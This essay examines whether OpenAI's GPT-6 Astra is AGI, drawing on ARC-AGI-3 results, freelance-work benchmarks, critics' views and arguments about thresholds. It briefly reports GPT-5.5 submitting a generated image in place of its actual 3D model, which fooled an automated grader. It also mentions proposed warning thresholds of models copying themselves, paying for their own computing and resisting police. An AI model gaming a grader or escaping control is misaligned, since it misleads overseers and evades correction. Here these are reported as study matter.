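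OpenAI as a company does not appear to have declared AGI. Asked at the briefing whether it was formally doing so, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report that Siegler quotes. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes the company as calling Astra "a generational leap in capability", which describes progress but doesn't mention a threshold. The magazine also reports that Sam Altman said in an earlier podcast interview that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saw no significance in declaring it.

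Jensen Huang was less cautious. On Monday 7 September he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement of the year. In March he had at least accepted his interviewer's definition of AGI. His commercial interest was also more direct this time, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

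Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point and then compares Astra with tests that others have proposed. That is probably the only way to proceed, but Astra could fail every one of those tests without contradicting anything either man said.

### Do Astra's weights change while people use it?

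OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra's weights stay fixed, and Brockman told Stratechery that the company wasn't discussing the model's internal details or architecture. All the other evidence suggests that they do. The interviewer asked whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously, instead of one that "learned, past tense". Brockman replied that whether memory gets "baked into the weights" was a detail, and that writing things down in a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". He didn't say that Astra learns continuously.

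The independent testers describe the same arrangement. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra carries notes, a record of its earlier reasoning, and summaries of long conversations from one move to the next. All of these are input to the model, not changes to its weights. OpenAI would presumably also advertise weight-level learning if it had got it to work in a commercial product. It is therefore reasonable to treat Astra as a fixed-weight system, although this is an inference and OpenAI could correct it.

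### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third generation of the tests that began with Chollet's grid puzzles. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to experiment to learn how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games draw only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that of an object, so general knowledge is little help.

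ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. For each level, ARC Prize recorded the median number of actions among the players who finished. A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Suppose the median player opens a gate after 20 moves. A program that opens it after trying 400 combinations has also finished the level, but it needed far more experience. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to detect that difference, which is also what matters in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

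ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's earlier reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction when a conversation gets long.

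The table shows Astra's scores on a set of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, and the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
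| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The bottom row may be more informative than the best scores with each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, which people usually quote. With the effort setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% when it could keep its earlier reasoning, but without that reasoning it never scored above 62.7% at any effort setting. Keeping the earlier reasoning therefore mattered more than the effort setting. In terms of the formula *f*(*W*, *C*), the weights *W* were presumably the same in all twelve runs, and a better *C* was enough to raise the score from mediocre to nearly perfect.

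More effort also tended to make a run cheaper, probably because a model that works out the rules early wastes fewer moves. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

The right score to use depends on the claim. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But people playing the games don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to how people play. It is also closer to what OpenAI sells. Its drawback is that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect what the model carries forward.

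### Fewer moves than the median player

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems, even after those systems could finish the games.

The comparison is fair to people in one respect, because players who gave up on a level don't count towards its median and can't make the human figure worse. But it may be biased towards Astra in another. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and it mentions no reward for using few moves. Players with about ten minutes per game and a bonus for finishing had good reason to press buttons freely, while Astra had no limit on how long it could think between moves.

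Astra's 99.9% run was expensive. Each attempt by a person cost ARC Prize about $12.78 before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Astra meets that standard on these games if efficiency is measured by the amount of practice, but perhaps not if it is measured by cost.

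Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. In one game it used a single short line to record the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player faced, and whether the player was carrying anything. In another it invented a shorthand for which mechanisms to extend or retract, and in what order. ARC Prize also tried a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way around, another for combat when enemies appeared, and then one for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

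This is learning by any ordinary standard, and it counts against the claim that a fixed-weight system can't learn a new skill. Astra had to discover rules that nobody had told it, write them down and use them. Agents in earlier experiments often wrote notes that made them perform worse. Astra's notes may have worked better partly because a game responds to every move at once, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a mistaken note soon leads to a failed prediction. The bookkeeper's assistant would not have that advantage, because a client may complain about an invoice two months later, or never, and two clients may want opposite things.

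The test also ends when the game does, so the score doesn't depend on whether Astra could still play a game a week later, or whether playing 50 games would make it better at the next one. An assistant with Astra's abilities might well work out a client's undocumented filing system in an afternoon, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether it would still know the system on Friday, or whether a year with the client would improve its judgement. Chollet's definition takes earlier experience and built-in knowledge into account, but counting moves measures only the experience gained inside the game, so the test can't show how much practice Astra had beforehand.

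When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It now considers Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games are narrow in scope and have fixed goals, unlike most of life.

### Astra's record on other tests

The AGI Society, which is connected with the annual AGI research conference, published its review a week after Astra's release. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it collected many that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain), an employment test, a robot student test, general video-game playing, driving, robotics, and ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage.

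Astra has results for only some of these tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra might well do at least as well, but that is an assumption. Other proposed tests are impractical for a language model. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a language model can't attempt without a robot.

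Astra's record is strongest in mathematics and computer work. The table gives some of the results in the AGI Society's review, most of which are OpenAI's own figures.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer software | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional tasks from many industries | 59.3% |
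| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very difficult academic questions | 57.2% |

These percentages don't share a scale, so averaging them would mean little. Together they cover a much wider range of tasks than a single benchmark would, but none of the tests requires a model to remember anything from the previous week.

Some people may also have credited Astra with a result from another model. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped verify it and convert it into a form that software can check. When the AGI Society wrote its review, the proof still needed independent scrutiny. Even if the proof is correct, it is evidence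 of what the internal model can do.

The distinction matters because Brockman didn't specify which system he meant. If he meant everything the company has built, the proof counts as evidence for his claim. But building one system that proves theorems and another that fills in forms does not amount to building a general system.

### Does Astra outperform people at most paid work?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by whether autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work, so good test scores alone don't meet it. One of the most direct attempts to measure something similar is the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000.

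The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives examples of what clients wanted, including a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a floor plan drawn from a scan, photographs and measurements. The agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. People then judge whether the result is at least as good as what a paid professional produced.

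Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) ("Will AI take over all remote work?") reports the ranking of 10 November 2026. The last column shows the percentages as numbers of projects.

| Model | Share of projects done well enough | About how many of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
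| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% | 41 |

Astra fell short of the professional on about 190 projects. The index also counts a tie as a success, which is more lenient than the Charter's requirement that a system "outperform" people. On this evidence, Astra does not meet OpenAI's definition, and by November an Anthropic model was doing twice as well.

A defender of Astra could reasonably object to the choice of projects. Jewellery models, animations and architectural drawings make up a much larger share of the index than of the economy, and they depend on visual skills that language models have often lacked. The judges also don't give credit for speed, though an employer might prefer a slightly worse report that arrives the same morning. The average project took a person 29 hours, while an agent gets at most 24 and may need far less.

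Astra does no better on spreadsheets, which are closer to ordinary office work. Snorkel AI, a company that hosts several benchmarks, lists results for MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks in building financial models. Astra came first, but it passed only 15.8% of the tasks in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 7.9% in ChatGPT, though the same model can solve nearly every problem in a set of research-level mathematics. We can't tell from a pass rate how many of the tasks a human analyst would have passed, so this is weaker evidence about outperforming people than the freelance projects are.

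Agents' Last Exam is more favourable to the claim. Its current version has 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, and OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for Astra. That score is the best starting point for an argument that Astra can do "most" work, but anyone making it would still have to show that passing a task means doing it better than the people who are paid for it.

OpenAI has its own benchmark for professional tasks, GDPval, but the headline results that the AGI Society quotes for Astra do not include a GDPval score. The value of such a score as evidence would also depend on how the work was graded. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models, but it then passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5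 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval's automated grader is not a full substitute for human experts.

All of these tests leave out a lot of paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark. Brand and Burnham, two researchers at Epoch AI, expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index has no conversations with clients and no jobs that last for months, which are the parts of bookkeeping where lasting memory would matter most. A fixed-weight system could therefore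 do very well on the index without ever getting to know a client.

The evidence doesn't cover physical work either. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots could do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they could do take up 34% of working hours. At least a third of working time is therefore physical, so if "most" means more than half of all hours, a system without a body would have to outperform people in more than three-quarters of the remaining hours. OpenAI could avoid this problem by limiting its definition to work on a computer, but the Charter doesn't do so.

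These results could soon be out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, the leading model would pass 50% in about another month. The remaining projects may be harder, and a score above 50% can't double. Still, the case against Astra rests on how much work it can do now, so the same case may soon be much weaker against its successors.

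### What the sceptics object to

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but such a gap would count only against definitions that require every human ability, like the one Demis Hassabis uses. Under the Charter's definition, a system could fail at many tasks that children can do and still be AGI if hardly anyone is paid to do them.

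Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the Charter's definition gives little weight to care or ethical judgement. OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools and memory. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. Her questions are good, but her conclusion goes a little too far, because without a stable definition Brockman's claim can be neither confirmed nor rejected.

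Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that two of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it are also unconvinced. One of them, Joscha Bach, says that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. He thinks it should know less than we do but learn better. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly meet this standard, since it learned the games from less practice than people did. But they don't resolve his objection to how much training it needs, and the cost of the runs somewhat supports his objection to the computing power.

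Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. This is one expert's experience and is hard to interpret. A system that could do everything Goertzel can do would satisfy many definitions of AGI, but he observed only that nothing he had seen Astra do was beyond him.

### The best case for Brockman

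Blaise Agüera y Arcas still thinks that AGI arrived with language models. He told Musser that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of tasks. His argument supports the claim that AGI exists, but it gives Astra no special role and would mean that AGI arrived several years before Brockman said it had.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, does concern Astra. It says that the model meets a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Unlike Huang and Brockman, Forrester is therefore protected from the suspicion that it chose a definition to suit the model. Its verdict is also modest, placing Astra at the first of four stages and adding that the model needs "the right harness". But Forrester sells planning advice to companies, and the piece ends by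 urging them to rethink their plans.

Brockman's argument is better than his slogans. He told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system behaves as we would expect of something "that can learn from you, that can adapt to what your needs are". If it does, he thinks it matters little whether the learning happens in the weights or on a scratchpad. This view is consistent with most published definitions, and Astra's improvement from 62.7% to 99.9% just by keeping more of its own reasoning strongly supports it.

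But the games didn't require Astra to learn from a person or adapt to anyone's needs, and the freelance projects ended before it would have had to. Brockman's evidence on that point is an anecdote that can be read for or against the claim. During 2026, OpenAI had painstakingly built up written skills to show its models how to do things at the company, but a number of these skills made Astra perform worse. Brockman takes this as a sign that the new model finds better methods by itself, and he may well be right. But if an assistant's knowledge of a client is stored in its notes, replacing the model could make some of those notes harmful, and somebody would have to find out which ones to delete.

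## Is there a single, final threshold to cross?

Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI "has arrived" implies that there is a line, with Astra on one side of it and earlier models on the other. What crossing such a line would settle depends on what we expect of it. A threshold can be final in three senses:

- It is the last step on a scale, with nothing above it.
- The verdict that a system has crossed it will never need revising.
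- A system that has crossed it lacks no essential ability.

When a trainee bookkeeper passes her final exam, the result is final in only one of these senses. Nobody will revise it unless the examiners made a mistake. But she will keep improving at the job, and she may still be hopeless with awkward clients, which the exam didn't cover.

Hardly anyone thinks AGI is the last step. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming very soon but "that's not the goal", because superintelligence would follow. Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him in *The Myth of AGI* as an example of how executives talk about the subject. The researchers who adopted the term AGI also expected machines to surpass people. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

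Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived with language models shows how one of the other two senses can hold without the other. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. If he is right, the verdict that AGI has arrived could be permanent, even though those models lacked abilities that most people consider essential.

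### Borderline cases

Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap, but if you keep removing grains, eventually no heap is left. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. It affects many ordinary words, including "tall", "bald" and "intelligent". Suppose an engineer made a million tiny improvements to an early chatbot and ended up with a machine that could do any job a person can. It would be hard to believe that any single improvement had turned the chatbot into AGI.

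Heaps still exist, and the engineer's final machine would still be very different from the chatbot. But well-informed people could disagree about many of the versions in between without anyone making a factual mistake. An announcement that a particular model is AGI may well be about one of these versions.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the approach to AGI with driving into the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving Los Angeles knows that she isn't there yet. Hours later, around Gilroy, her passengers may start to argue about whether they have arrived, which is a sign that they are close. One reader of *AGI is Here* similarly noted that "Which way is my house?" is a sensible question from across the city but stops making sense in the front garden. Another reader borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison with hikers climbing into a cloud. They can't say exactly when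 they entered it, which matters only because people in a cloud should rope themselves together.

These comparisons help explain why the arguments have become more frequent as the models have improved. Paul Graham, a computer scientist, made the point in August 2026: "We're standing on the finish line, so we're uncertain." *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, by the AI consultant Alan Thompson (2026), quotes the remark in a long list of milestones.

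But uncertainty about whether AGI has arrived is a sign that it is close only if everyone means the same thing by AGI. Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" and say that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it. On their account, people disagree about whether it has arrived because they never agreed on what it is. The term seems to have both borderline cases and competing definitions. Fixing a percentage for "most" in OpenAI's Charter would settle some borderline cases, but no percentage would turn the Charter's definition into François Chollet's. The dispute is also rather old to be a sign that AGI is near. Thompson's list includes a claim by the AI researcher Connor Leahy in November 2020 that GPT-3 was already AGI.

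### Uneven abilities

Heaps can be ordered by size, but AI systems often have no single order because their profiles are jagged. Suppose one assistant scores 95 for single tasks and 20 for remembering its clients, while another scores 60 and 80. If memory counts for 10% of the total, the first gets 87.5 and the second gets 62. If memory counts for half, they get 57.5 and 70. With a pass mark of 65, a different assistant qualifies each time, although neither has changed. Their order switches when memory counts for about 37%, and nothing about the assistants determines whether memory should count for more or less than that.

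This is a good argument against a threshold on a single total, but it doesn't rule out every kind of threshold. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, it ranks at least as high whatever the weights. So we could require a system to meet a minimum for each ability. This removes the need for weights but has the same problems as strict weakest-ability rules. Someone would also have to decide which abilities to include, and whether lasting memory is one of them.

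### The continuum from AGI to superintelligence

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, make do without an exact line. In *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), they describe a continuum with three regions:

- AGI is roughly as intelligent as one person, meaning that it reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do.
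- Universal AI is the theoretical upper limit, which Hutter's AIXI represents and no computer can reach.

The continuum is Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues use as background without calculating any scores. They argue that AGI and ASI don't need precise scores as long as the two are clearly far apart. They imagine ASI as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

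The comparison is to people in 2010 because human performance changes over time. People with better tools and textbooks can do more, and in the extreme case they could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. A fixed threshold relative to people therefore has to specify which year's people and which tools.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a more natural threshold, which doesn't require choosing a percentile: the point at which a system working alone does as well as the same system working with a large group of people. They set it aside because people working with a powerful AI might remain useful for a long time, so this threshold could be much higher than their own standard for ASI. It would be a poor definition of AGI for the same reason.

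Anyone placing a fixed-weight system on the continuum has to decide whether to place the finished model or the process that produced it. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, scored over a whole lifetime of experience. A finished language model would have to compete with a version of AIXI that had already seen the same training data. Two systems that perform equally well at release could have very different lifetime scores if only one of them kept learning.

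Even if ability lies on a continuum, AI could move along it quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they can't rule out that AI progress will accelerate. At that pace, AI might cross a wide borderline region in only a few months. Genewein and colleagues still doubt that AGI would bring one great transformation and think a series of them may be more likely.

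### Would anything happen at the line?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that crossing any such line would have abrupt consequences. *AGI is not a milestone*, their May 2025 article in AI Snake Oil, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it changed the world immediately. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that it won't change the world immediately.

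They argue that an ability has little economic value until people reorganise their work around it. Companies have to build products and train staff, and governments have to change laws, which took decades with electricity and computers. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year. On safety, they distinguish capability (what a system can do correctly) from power (what people allow it to do). A model that can design a medical experiment can't run one until somebody gives it a laboratory and patients, and people can refuse however capable the model is.

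They also think that we can recognise AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but a company that announces AGI on release day can describe only the system, not those effects. As an example, they imagine a much more competent version of o3, a model that OpenAI had just released. It could find any web page and run any program, so it could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. They accept that it would arguably be AGI under some definitions, but each user would have to teach it a new software library from scratch. An employer would learn more from knowing about this limitation than from knowing that the model had been called AGI.

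The economic argument is a strong reason to expect little change the day after an announcement. But it doesn't show much about whether a threshold exists, because people cross many real thresholds without immediate consequences, as when someone qualifies as a doctor but hasn't yet treated anybody. The claim about power is also partly a prediction that companies and governments will choose to keep control, and they may not.

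Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI systems that could improve themselves without limit. Some effects of that ability might be abrupt, and they want early warning of it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, so a system could have it without being AGI, or be AGI without having it. That suggests watching for several narrower thresholds instead. One reader of *AGI is Here* proposed four: a model that can copy itself to another server and earn enough to pay for its own computing, one that can replace a junior remote worker, one that a leading AI company would hire as a junior researcher, and a group of copies that the police would struggle to defeat. People would have good reason to act when a model crossed any of these thresholds, whatever they thought about AGI.

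### The case for drawing a line

Another reader of *AGI is Here*, the one who thought the term only means something in contrast to narrow AI, defended a single threshold. "AGI can't have exceptions," this reader wrote, proposing that the system has to beat 50% of human participants on every task that anyone can define. Under this rule, one computer task that a typical person can do and the system can't would show that the system is narrow.

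The rule is clear, but it would disqualify every human, because nobody beats the median at everything. Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, thinks that even human intelligence isn't truly general, according to il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è* ("Everyone is waiting for AGI, but nobody really knows what it is"). In ordinary use, "general" allows exceptions, as with a general hospital, which doesn't treat every disease.

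Whether a system meets a rule that allows no exceptions also depends on how long people look for one. Suppose a system has a 99.9% chance of passing any given task, and its failures are independent of each other. It has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tasks in a row, but the same system has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000. Even if it passed all 10,000, somebody could find an exception the next day, so a passing verdict would always be open to revision.

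The argument is still partly right, because some gaps matter much more than others. An AI bookkeeping assistant never needs to taste food, but if it can't retain what it learns about its clients, that will affect almost every job that lasts longer than a conversation. A system can have many scattered gaps and still be general, but a single gap that affects most kinds of long work is a good reason not to call it general.

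A fixed line would also be useful in practice. Without one, a company can announce AGI whenever that suits it, and a sceptic can respond to every new model with a new demand. Agreeing on a line in advance would restrain both. This is a good reason to choose a line, but it doesn't show that a natural one exists. People don't all mature on their eighteenth birthday, but a fixed voting age works better than arguing about each voter's maturity. Contracts and bets about AGI need agreed lines for the same reason.

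A threshold fixed in advance can also turn out to be the wrong one. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, and many people still didn't conclude that it was AGI. Anyone who had promised to accept the Turing test would have had to call GPT-4.5 AGI to keep that promise, even if they no longer believed that passing the test was enough.

### Thompson's countdown

Thompson tries to measure how close AI is to a single threshold with his "conservative countdown". It gives progress towards AGI as a percentage, which he raises when he thinks a new system justifies an increase. The figure was 94% in July 2025 and 98% a year later. He raised it to 99% in September 2026, and it was still 99% in late November.

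| Month | Countdown | Development that Thompson lists with the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 95% | Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google's system for controlling robots |
| November 2025 | 96% | Nested Learning, Google's design with weights that change at different speeds |
| January 2026 | 97% | A plan to put Google's models in Boston Dynamics' Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid robot's whole body |
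| September 2026 | 99% | Helix 2.5, a humanoid robot system tested in 30 unfamiliar homes |

A percentage point on Thompson's countdown has no fixed meaning. He added one point after a research paper and another after two companies announced plans, but none after the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 or the release of GPT-6 Astra. The countdown rose by 33 points in the 19 months before July 2025 and by only four in the next 12. Thompson was probably running out of points to award, though progress may have slowed to about a fifth of its earlier pace. In 2023, several people fitted curves to his figures to predict when they would reach 100%. Their dates ranged from January 2025 to October 2026, and all have passed.

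The milestones also came out of order. Thompson had associated truthful systems with about 50% on his countdown, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test with about 80%. His table marks both as unmet in 2025, when the countdown was already above 90%. He considered truthfulness achieved only in October 2026, after Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave false answers to 15% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 51% for Astra. He says Helix 2.5 fulfils the coffee test "at scale". The tasks he describes are tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and the highest success rate he gives is 56%.

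Thompson gives robots so much weight because his definition includes acting in the physical world. When a reader brought up Stephen Hawking, Thompson replied that Hawking had spent more than two decades in a fully working body before his illness. This is a fair point about how people develop, but it doesn't show that a machine must acquire intelligence the same way. Including physical ability in the definition is a legitimate choice, and it explains why the countdown hardly moves when language models improve.

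The role of learning is harder to work out. Thompson names adaptive learning as one of the remaining gaps, but his table of human abilities has no row for it. He gave a point for Nested Learning in 2025 and none for Google's "sleep" design in October 2026, although he called a model that keeps learning without forgetting "one of the last missing pieces". He doesn't say whether the weights have to change. In one test on his list, Astra drove a real Toyota around a course marked with cones. It got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, within a single conversation. Thompson sees this as a small sign of adaptive learning with no weight updates, but he didn't raise the figure for it.

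His notes are inconsistent about the last 1%. In October he wrote that it depended on one demonstration of fine assembly work, such as building IKEA furniture, and that this looked imminent. In later notes he described continual learning as unfinished, and then a robot's sense of temperature and texture. Yet the table already has ticks for furniture assembly and touch.

Reaching 100% would show that each ability existed somewhere, but not that any one machine had them all. Thompson says that "no single platform is required", so one robot could build the wardrobe, another could fold the towels, and a language model that controlled neither could supply the truthfulness. Reaching 100% wouldn't be the last step either, since Thompson keeps a separate checklist for superintelligence. The verdict would also be open to dispute, because he gives AGI two standards, the level of an average human and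 "as good or better than a human in every aspect", and a system could easily meet one and fail the other.

The countdown is still a useful record of what systems can do, especially in robotics. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 less than 60% in October 2025, when Thompson's figure was 95%. The two figures measure different things, so neither shows how far away AGI is in general.

### Who moved the goalposts?

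Thompson accused Hendrycks and colleagues of "moving the goalposts" that same month. He said AGI had always meant the abilities of an average person and that they had replaced that standard with an expert's. The history doesn't support his claim. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems that rival or surpass the human brain, and Thompson's own page includes the stricter standard of matching any human in practically every field.

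The general complaint that people keep raising the bar is stronger. Musser writes that after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary to keep people and machines apart. In October 2023, Sam Altman called AGI "the thing we don't have quite yet", which, if used as a definition, would mean AGI could never arrive. He also said that many people ten years earlier would have accepted something like GPT-4 or GPT-5 as AGI.

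Graham goes back further and makes the doubtful claim that "anyone in 1980" who saw the models of 2026 would have called them AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, tell a joke and play office politics, but also grease a car and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A language model would have amazed him, but it could not have done the physical tasks on his list.

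Others have lowered the threshold. Altman said in late 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and then, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. Demis Hassabis, who has kept to a strict definition, has said the term is being "watered down", partly by people raising money.

Huang is the clearest case. He loosened the definition of AGI for his March 2026 announcement and gave no definition in September. On an earnings call in between, he said AGI had already arrived "for many tasks" and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter, and he may be right*.

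It is fair to accuse someone of moving the goalposts if they change their standard after seeing a result and can't give a reason that would have been equally good beforehand. Huang's statements fit that description. Disagreement between people isn't enough to justify the accusation. Chollet and Altman have different standards, and neither has to defend the other's.

A test can be replaced without changing the standard. Chollet has kept the same idea of intelligence since 2019, through three generations of ARC tests. ARC Prize's refusal in September to call Astra AGI was also consistent with what it had said when it launched the latest test in March.

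## How do contracts, bets and forecasts decide whether AGI has arrived?

Contracts, bets and forecasting questions about AGI set a standard in advance and need someone to decide whether it has been met. Public announcements of AGI have no agreed judge. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, the head of a cryptocurrency company called him the "most credible referee", while Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

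### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, billions of dollars depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, and compared it to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

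The contract set a lower standard. It became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter. Microsoft and OpenAI had therefore tied a commercial agreement to the undefined phrase "most economically valuable work".

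In 2023 OpenAI said the six directors of its non-profit board would decide when it had reached AGI. Three of the six, including Altman and Brockman, worked for OpenAI. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system that qualified, according to VentureBeat. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to letting the board decide. But he warned of a possible "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the non-profit's mission.

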